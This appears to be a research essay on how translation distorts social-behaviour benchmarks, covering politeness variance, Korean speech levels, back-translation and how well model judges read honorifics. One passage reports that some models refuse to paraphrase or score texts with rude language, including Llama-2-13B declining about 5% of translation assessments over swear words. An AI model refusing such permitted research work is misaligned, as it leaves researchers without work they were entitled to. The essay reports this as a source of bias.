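Havaldar, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Style Alignment in Cross-Cultural Translation*, measured how much politeness varies before and after translation. For each language, they trained a model to predict how polite native speakers would find a text, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then compared native speakers' messages to other Wikipedia editors with messages translated from English. The table gives the standard deviation of politeness.

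| Language | Written by native speakers | Translated from English |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Japanese | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Chinese | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The translations cluster near neutral, and few are very rude or very polite. In Japanese, the spread of politeness scores shrinks by more than half. Some of this narrowing may come from the model that scored politeness, since models that predict ratings tend to avoid extreme values. The translation systems, which included GPT-4 and Google Translate, are also no longer the newest.

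Better prompts recovered part of the loss. With a plain request to translate, the correlation between the politeness of the original and of the translation averaged 0.53 overall and 0.39 for translations into Japanese. Asking the model to preserve the style raised these figures to 0.60 and 0.55. Giving it examples of native text with matching politeness raised both to 0.70. By the test above, a good part of the lost politeness and rudeness is therefore an artefact. A standard quality score for the translations did not reflect the loss, staying between 95 and 96 out of 100 throughout.

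Making text more formal also tends to soften it. In *Casual as an Anchor* (2026), GPT-4o rewrote English sentences in a formal style, and their sentiment became milder in every subject area. A translator that defaults to formal language may well soften a quarrel in the same way.

Some models sometimes refuse to process rude text. In *What's Taboo for You?* (2025), a model asked to paraphrase offensive sentences, with no instruction to tone them down, occasionally refused. In *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024), an older model, Llama-2-13B, refused to assess about 5% of the translations because the originals contained swear words, most of which expressed anger at an event rather than at a person. If researchers drop the episodes that a translator or checker refuses, they probably drop many of those with the lowest social-rules scores.

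Translation can also add offence. Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, found that 0% to 5% of translations, depending on the language, contained toxic words with no counterpart in the source. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), the report on a translation system for about 200 languages, states that a translator should render the toxic language in the source and add none, which is the standard a benchmark needs. This is hard to achieve in practice, since even *ReSeTOX* (2023), which also counts deleted toxicity as a serious mistake, uses a method for preventing added toxicity that sometimes just deletes the word.

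### A social benchmark in Chinese and English

*SOCIALEVAL* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a translated benchmark of social behaviour with results in both languages. Screenwriters wrote 153 branching stories in Chinese, each with about 100 lines of dialogue. At every branch, the tested model picks the protagonist's next line from two or so options, and each path leads to an ending the writers marked as success or failure. In a second task, the model answers 2,493 multiple-choice questions about which line shows a given interpersonal ability, such as persuasion or anger management. No judge scores the conversation, so the results can show only whether translation affects the model playing the character.

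GPT-4o translated the stories into English, with instructions to keep the tone and emotion, translate idioms by their implied meaning and make pronoun references clear. These instructions covered several of the errors above. Professional translators reviewed the translations and accepted 97% on average. The scores still differed, and the table gives the percentage of goals reached and of ability questions answered correctly.

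| | Goals, Chinese | Goals, English | Abilities, Chinese | Abilities, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 47.1 | 45.7 | 77.6 | 75.4 |
| GPT-4o | 44.6 | 42.7 | 74.8 | 72.0 |
| GLM-4 | 43.4 | 38.7 | 74.7 | 69.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38.1 | 35.1 | 71.8 | 67.5 |
| People (average) | 61.8 | 55.2 | 80.2 | 79.1 |

All 19 models in the main results did worse in English on both tasks, by about three points on average, and the difference was statistically significant. The drop was nearly uniform across models, and only three of the 171 pairs of models changed order on the goal task.

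The lower scores in English are surprising, because models such as Llama learned mostly from English text. The translation may have blurred cues that a player needs, or the stories may reward behaviour that makes more sense in a Chinese setting. Chen and colleagues also translated the test prompt, so the language of the instructions changed along with that of the stories. The results for people don't show which explanation is right, because different people took each version and each person played only 14 stories.

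The proportional drop was largest in the 20 stories about manipulation and open conflict, where the models' average success fell from 20.3% to 16.7%. In the cooperative and helpful stories, their average fell from 46.6% to 43.8%. A translation that softened the hostility could produce this pattern, but 20 stories is a small sample, and people did about equally well on those stories in both languages (51.3% and 50.0%).

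In another check, five models wrote the protagonist's next line freely. Their line resembled one of the written options in 67% of cases in Chinese and 60% in English, so the English options were slightly further from what a model would say unprompted. Stilted translation could explain this, but so could options that reflect a Chinese way of handling the situation. The 97% acceptance rate doesn't show which explanation is right, because reviewers can accept a line as faithful even if it is less pointed than the original. A second, independent English translation would have allowed the test for an artefact, but the study used only one.

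### What machine-translated conversation loses

Haznitrama and Oh had ten systems translate lines from film and television subtitles between Arabic, Bengali, Indonesian and Korean, in all 12 directions, for 5,624 scenarios per system. For each scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a checklist of about 16 yes-or-no questions and judged the translations against it. The questions covered whether the meaning was right, whether the intent and tone came across, and whether the line suited the relationship between the speakers. The table shows average pass rates by the language of the translation.

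| Translated into | Meaning | Intent and tone | Social fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 70% | 57% | 51% |
| Bengali | 85% | 72% | 68% |
| Indonesian | 84% | 75% | 66% |
| Korean | 83% | 67% | 56% |

Every system declined in this order. Ordinary quality metrics missed many of the failures. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best system, but of its translations that a given metric ranked in the top quarter, 10% to 12% met no more than 60% of their checklist.

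The size of the decline is less certain than its direction. In Korean, the judge passed 61% of the criteria, while an estimate based on native speakers' answers was 80%. The gap between judge and people was smaller for meaning than for the other two layers, so part of the decline may be due to the judge's severity. But the native speakers could have missed errors, because they read only the translation and couldn't know whether a pleasant line had been nasty in the original.

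The larger problem for a social-rules score is what the study counts as a successful translation. Haznitrama and Oh removed lines with profanity, insults or slurs, about 6% of the total. In their main instructions, they also told the translator to adjust the tone to the norms of the target culture, and they list keeping a blunt refusal among the faults of one failed translation. Softening a refusal may help an interpreter's clients get along, but in a benchmark it changes the behaviour being scored. The study therefore shows that social fit is the hardest part of dialogue to translate, but it does not show how often rudeness survives translation.

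Its comparison of instructions is still useful for translating a benchmark. On a set of difficult lines, translations met 36.4% of the criteria when the instructions asked for a literal translation, and 40.3% when they also described the scene. With a longer brief that stated the purpose and audience and asked for the source's register as far as the language permits, translations met 49.0%. Detailed cultural guidance and freedom to adapt added only 2.3 points. A benchmark translator could probably drop the clause on cultural adjustments from the brief that scored 49.0% and keep most of the benefit.

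### Back-translation

The usual check on a translation is to have someone else translate it back and compare the result with the original. Survey researchers adopted this as standard through the psychologist Richard Brislin, because answers from two countries are comparable only if both groups answered the same question. *Questionnaires for Everyone* (2024) describes the aim as making the original and the translation interchangeable.

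Back-translation reveals many plain errors of meaning. For *AskQE* (2025), researchers planted omissions, additions and altered details in translations, then asked GPT-4 whether each error was still visible in the back-translation. GPT-4 judged that 87% to 90% were still visible, depending on the type of error.

One reason back-translation can miss errors is that the second translator can repair the first one's mistake. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a study of manuals for farm machinery, cites an early example with the idiom "tit for tat". A word-for-word translation may mean nothing to its readers, yet translating it back restores the English idiom perfectly. Errors in tone can cancel out in the same way. If the Korean version of the dinner makes the junior too harsh and the second translator softens everything a little, the back-translation matches the original.

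Back-translation can also miss a change in tone even when no errors cancel out. If a translator makes a curt line neutral and the back-translation keeps it neutral, a reviewer who compares only the facts will find no error. Automatic comparisons are worse at detecting such changes. *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar* (2026), an audit of Chinese versions of benchmarks, checked the quality of its back-translations only with BLEU, which measures overlap in words and short phrases. "Will you sit down?" and "Sit down, will you?" contain the same words but differ in politeness. Stricter thresholds don't necessarily catch changes in tone either. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) reports that language differences in models' interpersonal advice mostly persist among prompts with a back-translation similarity of at least 0.95, but this finding calls for caution because the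 tone of those prompts may still have changed.

Back-translation can reassure people more than it should. In one experiment that *INVAR-Agri* reviews, 52 users became more confident in their translations, although the translations did not improve. In another, with physicians, back-translation caught critical errors in medication instructions more often than an automatic quality estimate. For social episodes, it will likewise probably reveal when a translation has changed who missed a deadline, but it may not reveal when the translation has changed how rude somebody was about it.

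A researcher can also have the judge score the back-translated text. *Spanish and LLM Benchmarks* (2024) suggests a similar check for a knowledge test, which is to translate the questions that got different answers back into English and run them again. In the dinner example, the same judge would score the original English and the back-translated English under the same English instructions. If one gets −1 and the other −4, and repeated scoring rules out noise, then the translation out of English or the translation back changed something. Equal scores are weaker evidence, because errors in the two translations may have cancelled out.

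### Several renderings and native readers

Using several independent renderings comes closest to applying the artefact test directly. In the notation used earlier for scores, it adds one term:

$$S_{i,l,k,r} = q_i + b_l + c_{i,l} + t_{i,l,k} + e_{i,l,k,r}$$

Here $t_{i,l,k}$ is whatever rendering k adds to the score of episode i in language l. We can't separate $t$ from $c$ with only one rendering, but the differences between the scores of several renderings show how large $t$ is, and averaging those scores reduces it. If $t$ has a standard deviation of one point, its average over four independent renderings has a standard deviation of half a point. If three Korean renderings of the dinner score −4, −4 and −3, the harsh score is unlikely to be one translator's slip. If they score −4, −1 and −1, the first rendering is worth checking for a translation error.

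Averaging can't remove an error that all the translators share. If four models all make the wording more neutral and polite, every translation of a quarrel will be softened, and the shift will end up in $b$ or $c$, where it looks like an effect of the language itself. The translations should therefore come from different kinds of translator, including at least one person instructed to keep rude lines rude.

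Comparing different translations of the same passage can also help find errors, although the evidence comes from a distant field. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) tested two ways of picking the riskiest 20% of 3,000 English translations from Pali. Back-translation caught 139 major errors. A score based mainly on how unusual the source passage was, and partly on how much a translation differed from others of the same passage, caught 147. Both methods caught the same 128 errors, and each missed around 30% of all major errors.

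Only readers can judge whether the tone is right, and they need to be asked about it separately from the meaning. Tenzer and colleagues asked fifty native speakers of Japanese to rate the politeness, directness and formality of translated workplace e-mails, and how likely they would be to comply with the request in each one. For an episode, readers could say what each character wants, who is responsible for the deadline, and how rude each line is before seeing the judge's scores.

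The translation errors that readers can detect depend on which languages they know. Readers who know only Korean respond to the text without the English original to help them guess what an odd line meant. But if they find the junior ruder than English readers do, the translator may have made the line harsher, or Korean readers may expect more deference. Bilingual readers can compare the two versions line by line and say whether they are equally forceful, though knowing both languages may make them more forgiving of a stilted phrase. *Towards the B-TAMBiT* (2020) uses both kinds of reader in translating a survey from English into French. After back-translation and an adjudicator's decision, monolingual and bilingual people try out the translation, which can reveal discrepancies that the earlier steps missed. Bilingual readers may be hard to find for less common language pairs. Haznitrama and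 Oh could not find suitable ones for their 12 translation directions, so their raters saw only the translations.

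## Politeness forms that do not carry over between languages

An English translation of the Seoul dinner can change the score even if it has no errors and keeps the junior's argument as blunt as it was in Korean. The polite verb endings disappear in English, so a judge reading the translation cannot see the junior stop using them, which was the only thing the junior did wrong.

Unlike a translation artefact, this loss remains in even the best English translation, because English has no equivalent of the Korean ending. A translator can add "sir", an explanation or a harsher word, but any of these would attribute to the junior something they did not say.

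The direction of translation should therefore affect how much scores vary between renderings of the same episode. Every competent translation from Korean into English loses the politeness endings, so the English versions will probably get similar scores, and a researcher could mistake that agreement for a sign that nothing is missing. In the notation used earlier, this loss belongs to $c_{i,l}$, the effect of the language on the episode. A translator working from English into Korean has to choose an ending for every sentence, and two competent translators can choose differently. Scores for their versions may vary a good deal, and this variation belongs to $t_{i,l,k}$, the contribution of one particular rendering.

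### One line at three speech levels

Korean traditionally has six speech levels, which are sets of verb endings that depend on the speaker's relation to the listener. *LoCar* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2026), an evaluation of voice assistants for cars, uses the three most common in modern conversation. Hapsyo is formal and polite, and suits a first meeting between strangers or a safety alert. Haeyo is the ordinary polite level. Hae is casual, and people use it mostly with close friends and family.

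Suppose a junior employee wants to tell a senior colleague, "You set the deadline yourself." Korean speakers avoid calling a senior "you", so the junior uses the colleague's title, *gwajangnim*, which means roughly "section manager" and ends in the respectful suffix *-nim*.

| Speech level | The junior's line | Parts of the verb |
|---|---|---|
| Hapsyo | *Naljja-neun gwajangnim-i jeonghasyeotseumnida.* | set + respect for the subject + past + formal polite ending |
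| Haeyo | *Naljja-neun gwajangnim-i jeonghasyeosseoyo.* | set + respect for the subject + past + polite ending |
| Hae | *Naljja-neun gwajangnim-i jeonghaesseo.* | set + past + casual ending |

All three mean "You set the date", or, word for word, "date, manager set". The polite versions contain two marks of respect. The *-sy-* in the middle of the verb honours the person who set the date, and the ending is polite to the listener. Here they are the same man, but the junior could still drop one mark and keep the other. *Jeonghasyeosseo*, for example, honours the manager with *-sy-* but addresses him with a casual ending. The casual line still has *-nim* on the title, so some deference remains.

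The junior might speak in the polite haeyo style for the first half of the evening while the senior answers in the casual hae style, then switch to hae in the middle of the argument. A Korean reader will probably notice the switch at once but still needs context to interpret it. If the senior had earlier invited the junior to use casual speech by saying "*Mal pyeonhage hae*" ("speak comfortably"), the switch could show that the two have grown closer. Koreans also use casual endings when talking to themselves, even near a superior, so muttering *jeonghaesseo* half-audibly could be less offensive than saying it to the manager's face.

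The same ending can raise or lower the relationship score. An English judge may also miss the invitation, because "speak comfortably" sounds like advice to relax.

### Rank, closeness and face

The classic account of such forms is "The Pronouns of Power and Solidarity" (1960), in which the psychologist Roger Brown and the literary scholar Albert Gilman studied European languages with two words for "you", such as French *tu* and *vous*. They called the familiar form T and the polite form V, after Latin *tu* and *vos*.

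Brown and Gilman described two principles behind the choice between T and V, power and solidarity. When power decides, the superior says T and receives V. When solidarity decides, both people use the same form, T if they are close and V if they are distant. Brown and Gilman thought solidarity had largely displaced power in much of Europe, although the more powerful person usually still had the right to suggest a change to T. They also noted that a speaker can briefly break the usual pattern to express a feeling, such as contempt.

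Korean speech levels express more than French pronouns do, but the account fits the dinner fairly well. Usage is unequal at first, since the junior says haeyo and the senior says hae. When the junior switches to hae, usage becomes equal, as it would be between friends. Nobody with the right to propose that change has done so, so most readers would take the switch as defiance. An English translation uses "you" for both people throughout, which hides both the initial inequality and the switch.

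Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, in *Politeness* (1987), explained politeness as protection of face. Face, in their sense, is a person's public self-image, which includes the wish to be liked and the wish to be left free of impositions. Requests, criticism and disagreement threaten it, so speakers soften them. Brown and Levinson expressed the seriousness of a threat as a sum:

$$W_x = D(S,H) + P(H,S) + R_x$$

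Here $W_x$ is the weight of act x, $D$ is the social distance between speaker S and hearer H, $P$ is the hearer's power over the speaker, and $R_x$ is how much the act imposes in the culture in question. Nobody measures these on a common scale, so the formula mainly means that politeness should increase with each of $D$, $P$ and $R_x$. Asking a manager to admit a mistake at a staff dinner scores high on both power and imposition. On this account, the polite ending is one way to soften the request, and a translator into English can use hedges, apologies or hints instead.

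Two Japanese linguists argued that speakers often use honorifics because the situation calls for them, rather than as a strategy. Yoshiko Matsumoto (1988) pointed out that Japanese speakers have to choose a level of politeness even for a sentence that threatens nobody. "Today is Saturday" can be *Kyō wa doyōbi da*, *desu* or *de gozaimasu*, in rising order of politeness, and no form is neutral in every situation. Sachiko Ide (1989) distinguished politeness that a speaker chooses to achieve something from *wakimae*, or discernment, which is recognising one's place in a situation and using the form that goes with it. For Ide, using an honorific for a professor is closer to making a verb agree with its subject than to paying a compliment.

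*Should We Respect LLMs?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a study of polite prompts in English, Chinese and Japanese, notes that Japanese shop staff almost always use honorifics with customers, even those who speak casually to them. The honorifics don't show that a staff member likes or fears a particular customer, since another customer would get the same forms. (The first author is not the Yin who tested whether judges prefer English.)

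The two accounts disagree about harmless remarks. Suppose the junior tells the senior that it is raining, using the casual ending. The remark imposes nothing, so $R_x$ is close to zero, and on Brown and Levinson's account the missing politeness should matter less than it does in the accusation. On Ide's account, the junior owes the senior the polite form whatever the sentence is about, so the weather remark is also a breach. A researcher could give a judge both lines, each with the casual ending and with the polite one. If the judge takes off points only in the accusation, it is probably reacting to the accusation and not to the form.

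Ide's account is also incomplete, because the junior's endings change during the dinner while the senior's rank does not. Shigeko Okamoto (1999) found that Japanese speakers also mix honorific and plain forms in real conversations, in ways that rank and age alone do not explain. Most plausibly, steady use of a form mainly marks the speaker's place, while a sudden departure from it expresses an attitude. Tenzer and colleagues combine the two ideas differently, describing *wakimae* as adjusting one's language to protect both people's face.

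SOTOPIA's social-rules score gives no credit for courtesy, which suits honorifics that only mark the speaker's social position. If a translator treats every Korean honorific as a deliberate courtesy, a junior speaker will seem to flatter and apologise repeatedly in English. The judge may then lower the believability score for excessive politeness, even though the junior's Korean was normal.

### Whether "sir" or a note can replace the ending

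Translators often make up for a missing form by conveying its meaning elsewhere in the text, a technique called compensation. The table compares the two Korean lines with three English versions of the switch. The entries are predictions about what a careful judge could infer, not measurements.

| Version | Rank | Intimacy | Offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean, polite ending | The junior acknowledges the senior's position | Some distance, as usual at work | None from the form |
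| Korean, dropped ending | The junior stops acknowledging it | Closeness, if the senior invited it | Probably serious in an argument |
| "You set the date," before and after | Known only from job titles | No information | Only the bluntness of the accusation |
| "You set the date, sir," then "You set the date" | Clear at first | "Sir" sounds distant | Weak, since people leave out "sir" all the time |
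| "You set the date," with a note that the junior has stopped using polite endings | Clear | Depends on the rest of the episode | Visible, but the judge must decide how serious it is |

"Sir" is a poor match for the polite Korean verb ending, mainly because English speakers don't have to use it. Suppose the junior speaks twenty sentences in Korean. Every verb has an ending, and the ending changes in the last ten sentences. A translator would use "sir" perhaps twice in the first ten English sentences, because using it in all of them would make the junior sound like a soldier. Its absence from the last ten would then be easy to miss. "Sir" can also sound sarcastic in an argument, so adding it could make polite Korean lines sound rude in English.

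Adding a harsher word to preserve the effect, as in "You set the date, pal", is an avoidable error. It would make the offence unmistakable, but it would also turn a missing courtesy into a taunt, and a judge that took off points for the taunt would be scoring something the translator added.

The note works better because SOTOPIA's transcripts already include gestures and actions, so a line such as "The junior stops using polite verb endings" would fit the format. It also restores the main event of the scene. Such notes could probably recover much of the lost information in a benchmark whose episodes contain one clear change of register.

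A translator's note can't recover everything lost in translation. A Korean reader takes in the verb endings along with the rest of the sentence, but a note singles one out and makes it seem important. The judge might then take off more points than it would have for the Korean text. The translator also decides which changes to annotate, and a note could make a routine switch between the two polite levels look meaningful. If the note calls the switch "disrespectful", the judge can simply accept the translator's verdict instead of forming its own.

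To check how much of the change comes from the mere presence of a note, a researcher can have the judge score the flat English version three times: without a note, with the note about the endings, and with an equally long note about something trivial, such as the junior putting down a glass. If both notes lower the social-rules score equally, the judge is reacting to the interruption. Only the extra drop from the note about the endings can count as recovered information. Even a large drop would not show that the score matches the one a judge would give the Korean text, so the researcher also has to compare it with the Korean score.

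Compensation is therefore a partial solution at best. It works for a single event that a note can describe neutrally, but much less well for respect expressed throughout the surrounding conversation. Jeong and colleagues left the speech levels out of a table of translated examples in their paper because the English versions do not show the difference.

### When the target language demands a choice

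Translating from English into Korean, Japanese or French causes the opposite problem, because the translator has to add information that the original doesn't contain. An English "you" becomes *tu* or *vous* in French. Two characters can each use either form, which gives four combinations. The three Korean levels give nine combinations. Both characters use the same level in three of them and different levels in the other six. The English text may fit several of these combinations.

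The choice is easy when the characters are strangers, like the buyer and seller of the antique chair. Having both use haeyo in Korean, or *vous* in French, would be safe. Friends of different ages are harder, because a translator could defend either of two choices. If both friends speak haeyo, they may sound more distant than they did in English, and the judge could lower the relationship score. If the older one speaks hae and the younger one haeyo, the translation introduces an inequality that the English lines did not express.

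Characters who are acquaintances can't see each other's age, but the translator can. A translator who consults the profiles may make a younger character defer to an older one. The Korean judge would then read deference based on information the characters don't have.

When two friends start shouting in English, a translator into Korean can keep their speech levels as they were or lower one friend's level to convey anger. This choice recurs throughout the episode. Keeping the levels may make the Korean milder than the English. Lowering one, by dropping a polite verb ending, adds an act that was not in the English and that a Korean judge can penalise separately from the shouting.

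Tenzer and colleagues show how a model makes these choices. Native English speakers at a large technology company wrote five fictional e-mails from an American employee to a supervisor. The e-mails contained a request, a refusal, a disagreement, an apology and a message of thanks. GPT-4.5 translated each into Japanese with three different prompts. The first only asked for a translation, the second also identified the reader as a Japanese supervisor, and the third added an explanation of Japanese business etiquette.

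With the bare instruction, the model kept the supervisor's first name and added a respectful suffix, *-san* or *-sama*. First names are normal in an American office, but Japanese employees would normally use a supervisor's family name with a title. So the translation combined a familiar name with a respectful suffix, although the original expressed no special familiarity or respect. When the instruction named the reader, the model switched to family names. With the etiquette instructions, it also added job titles.

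The pronoun "I" means very little by itself in English, but using its equivalent in Japanese can be part of an admission. The researchers counted 19 passages in the English e-mails that presented the sender as the one acting, usually with "I", and at most one in the Japanese versions, since Japanese writers normally leave such pronouns out. The exception was the apology, in which both detailed prompts produced an explicit reference to the sender as a way of accepting full responsibility.

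The most worrying change for a benchmark is in the request, where the American writer asks for two more days because a colleague has not updated a dashboard. Following the etiquette instructions, the model added a phrase meaning "my failure to check properly". Japanese writers use such self-criticism to soften requests, but the original writer admitted no such failure. At the Seoul dinner, where the junior's goal is to get someone to admit responsibility, a polite phrase like this could change the goal score as well as the tone.

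Fifty native Japanese speakers then rated all 15 translations. The table gives averages on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Prompt | Appropriate tone | Willingness to comply |
|---|---|---|
| "Translate" | 5.52 | 5.41 |
| Japanese supervisor named | 5.72 | 5.55 |
| Etiquette explained | 5.83 | 5.64 |

The improvement from the bare instruction to the etiquette prompt was statistically significant on both measures, but only 0.31 and 0.23 points. The difference between the two more detailed prompts was not significant on either. Five e-mails, one model and one direction of translation are also weak evidence for a general claim, and 41 of the 50 raters were women. The study does show that context in the prompt can change which politeness forms a model uses. The raters never saw the English and were judging what suits a Japanese office, so their ratings don't measure which version is closest to the original.

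Fixing a politeness level in advance avoids the choice only if the level has an equivalent in every language. Yin and colleagues built politeness levels for their prompts in English, Chinese and Japanese. Two of the authors wrote four basic levels in each language, native speakers refined these into eight, and other native speakers ranked the results in a questionnaire. The rankings show the order of the levels within each language, but not whether level 6 in Japanese is as polite as level 6 in English. Yin and colleagues also note that Chinese has some polite forms like those of Japanese, but that social change has weakened them and most respect in Chinese is not explicit. A translation from Japanese into Chinese can therefore lose register, even though the languages share many cultural references.

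### Whether judges read the forms

Keeping the episode in Korean preserves the endings, but the judge still has to recognise them. The most direct evidence on this comes from LoCar, in which Jeong and colleagues had three annotators per answer mark whether a car assistant kept to an assigned speech level. Eight language models then made the same decisions, and the researchers counted how often each model agreed with the majority of the annotators.

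| Assigned level | Answers | Model judge alone | With a check of endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hae | 101 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Haeyo | 96 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Hapsyo | 54 | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| All | 251 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The agreement figures are averages over the eight models, which confused the two polite levels most often. Some models may hardly have distinguished them at all. Three agreed with people on 39% of the hapsyo answers, the same result a judge would get by accepting every answer, since people had accepted 21 of the 54. A judge that rejected every answer would have agreed with people on 61%, more than the average model did.

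The added check uses a small model to split the answer into sentences and a rule to compare each sentence's ending with the assigned level. If any ending belongs to the wrong level, the answer fails. Otherwise the judge decides as before. With the check, GPT-5-mini's agreement on hapsyo rose from 0.48 to 1.00. DeepSeek-v3.1's rose from 0.78 to 0.87, an increase that was not statistically significant.

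The figure of 0.94 may be somewhat optimistic. Jeong and colleagues noticed the confusion while calibrating their judges on these human labels, then added the check and reported the improvement on the same labels. Agreement among the annotators also varied, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.95 for hae but 0.65 for hapsyo. None of the models was among the newest in 2026, and the stronger ones needed the check less.

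The results for the dinner are less alarming than the average suggests, because the junior switches from haeyo to hae, which the models recognised fairly well even without the check. The three judges that Jeong and colleagues selected for their final evaluation agreed with people on 86% to 90% of the hae answers. A judge would be more likely to miss a senior manager's switch from haeyo to cold, formal hapsyo during a quarrel.

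Recognising an ending is also much easier than deciding what it means. In the car, every sentence should have the assigned ending, so any other ending is a mistake, but in an episode a different ending can signal an insult, friendship or a remark muttered to oneself. The check would still be useful before scoring, because a program could label each line's speech level for the judge, which would then only have to interpret the changes.

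Such a program would need to check more than the last syllable, because LoCar's short lists of typical endings include *-da* and *-kka* under both hae and hapsyo. Jeong and colleagues describe the check as a filter for clear mismatches, not a full classifier. It also ignores *-sy-*, the mark of respect inside the verb, so a line that keeps *-sy-* but drops the polite ending would get the same label as one that drops both.

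If agents act out the episode in Korean, the labels would also record the agents' own mistakes. Jeong and colleagues tested eleven models as car assistants, and the models often mixed up haeyo and hapsyo too. Korean speakers move between the two in ordinary polite conversation, so a benchmark should not count every such change as a social event. A switch to hae deserves more attention, but even that could be the model's mistake rather than the character's intention.

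Other work suggests that models have trouble inferring a relationship from politeness forms. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Are They Lovers or Friends?*, asked nine models to identify the relationship between speakers in about a thousand dialogues from English and Korean film scripts. Annotators fluent in the language of the dialogue had marked relationships as highly likely, less likely or unlikely. The proprietary models got about 75% to 80% right in English and 58% to 69% in Korean. Across the models, 10% to 25% of answers named a relationship that the annotators had marked as unlikely.

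This gap is striking because Korean grammar conveys more about rank and closeness in dialogue than English grammar does. Jeong and colleagues cite the study as evidence that complex honorifics are part of the difficulty. But the films also differ, and the models have probably learned from far more English than Korean text, so we can't be sure that honorifics explain the whole gap. The result is still a reason for caution about relationship scores, because a judge that mistakes the starting relationship will probably also misjudge how it changed.

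Park, Kim and Kim (2025), in *Too Polite to be Human*, compared how models and Korean speakers interpreted situations that varied in rank, closeness and emotional tone. Korean speakers took the relationship and the context into account, while the models relied more on surface strategies. Most of the models showed too much empathy and struggled when the relationship was ambiguous. Neither larger models nor models with extra training on Korean did significantly better. The task concerned empathy, so it doesn't show how the models would score rudeness, but a judge with the same tendency might read the junior's casual ending as a sign of warmth.

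### People agree on the relationship more than on the power

People don't always agree about rank, even in their own language. In *The Shape of Power*, Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) had two native speakers annotate each of 38 scenes from French films and 62 from Egyptian ones. They measured agreement with Gwet's AC2, which corrects for chance and works better than some other measures when some answers are very common. As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement.

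| What the annotators had to identify | French | Egyptian Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Category of relationship | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Familiarity | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Difference in social status | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Difference in power | 0.57 | 0.44 |

Annotators mostly agreed on the characters' relationships but agreed much less on who had power over whom. Agreement was not always higher on visible facts than on matters of interpretation. In Egyptian Arabic, for example, it was only 0.52 on education but high on differences in social status. French agreement on power was also moderate, although French pronouns often mark whether two speakers are equals. The researchers did not examine the pronouns separately, so it is unclear whether *tu* and *vous* helped annotators agree.

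The study used different films for each language and only two annotators per scene, so its results are weak evidence about whether French or Egyptian viewers see power more clearly. They provide no evidence about the effect of translation, because the study translated no scenes.

Gemini-3.1-Pro, the best text-only model, agreed with human annotators much more on the category of relationship (0.82 in French and 0.92 in Arabic) than on power differences (0.32 and 0.23). So a judge may correctly identify two characters as colleagues and still misjudge which of them can be rude without consequences. When models disagreed with annotators who had labelled a character's power as coercive, they most often called it legitimate authority, a mistake that could lead a judge to excuse a manager's bullying.

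The models also over-interpreted conventional phrases. In the Egyptian scenes, they inferred characters' religion from expressions such as *inshallah* ("God willing"), where the annotators often found too little evidence to decide. A polite Korean ending can lead to a similar mistake, because a judge may infer personal respect from a form that the speaker would use with any senior.

Researchers who collect human ratings to check a judge can ask these questions separately. Raters of the dinner could first identify each speaker's job, the endings they use and where the endings change. They could then rate how far the junior challenged the senior and how much this damaged the relationship. Raters should agree closely about the endings, but may disagree about the challenge even when they noticed the same ending. If a judge differs from the raters on the endings, it has misread the Korean. If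 it differs only on the challenge, the researcher needs to know how much the raters disagreed with one another before calling the judge wrong.

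## When a different score is the right one

An episode can get different scores in English and Japanese even if the translation is free of errors and preserves the politeness forms, and the judge reads every ending correctly. The two communities may have different normative expectations, which are shared beliefs about what a person in a given situation should do. Both scores can then be right, in which case a researcher who adjusts one to match the other makes the benchmark less accurate.

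A researcher who shows that Japanese offices have stricter rules about addressing a manager also has to decide whether those rules apply to the episode, and the language of the text isn't enough to decide that.

### Two arguments

The setting argument supports a constant score:

1. Whether a character broke a norm depends on the norms of the place where the episode happens.
2. Translation changes the language of the text but doesn't move the episode.
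3. The social-rules score should depend only on whether the character broke the norms that apply, and how badly.
4. A translated episode should therefore get the same score as the original.

The audience argument supports a changed score:

1. The language of an evaluation signals whom it is for.
2. Those people have their own expectations about behaviour.
3. A score is useful to them only if it reflects those expectations.
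4. The score should therefore follow the expectations of the people who speak the language.

The setting argument is appealing when applied to laws, which SOTOPIA's social-rules score covers along with manners. A 20-year-old who drinks a beer at an office party in Ohio breaks the law, because the drinking age there is 21, though it is 20 in Japan. Translating the scene into Japanese doesn't make the beer legal, and it is hard to see why etiquette should work differently.

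However, the premise about place is too simple. A law firm and a skateboard shop on the same street in Columbus have different manners, so the relevant norms are those of the community the characters belong to in that situation. If the community isn't clear from the text, the argument can't be used to decide which norms apply.

The audience argument is most convincing for a company that wants to release a conversational agent in Japan, because its managers would learn little from a score based on Ohio manners. But they need a test in which the agent deals with people in Japan. Scoring an Ohio meeting by Osaka standards is a poor substitute, because the agent might behave differently if the scenario were set in Osaka. A Japanese translation is also weak evidence that the score is meant for a Japanese audience, since researchers may translate an episode only because their raters read Japanese.

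The audience argument hardly works for the relationship score. If a manager in Ohio doesn't mind when an employee calls him Dave, their relationship doesn't suffer just because a reader in Osaka would have minded. The reader may guess that he minded because of her own expectations, but that guess would be wrong.

The two arguments can both be sound if one is about whether the character broke the norms of her own office and the other is about how people in Osaka would see her behaviour. A benchmark could report both quantities under separate names, but it shouldn't report a single score that measures the first in English and the second in Japanese.

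### Four test cases

The scenes below are invented.

| Case | Setting argument | Audience argument |
|---|---|---|
| An Ohio office episode, translated into Japanese | Same score as in English | Score by Japanese expectations |
| The same episode, relocated to Osaka | Score by Osaka norms | Score by Japanese expectations |
| One Spanish text, read in Madrid and in Mexico City | One score, if the text names the place | Two scores for the same text |
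| A bilingual family at dinner | Score by the family's norms | Unclear, since the family speaks two languages |

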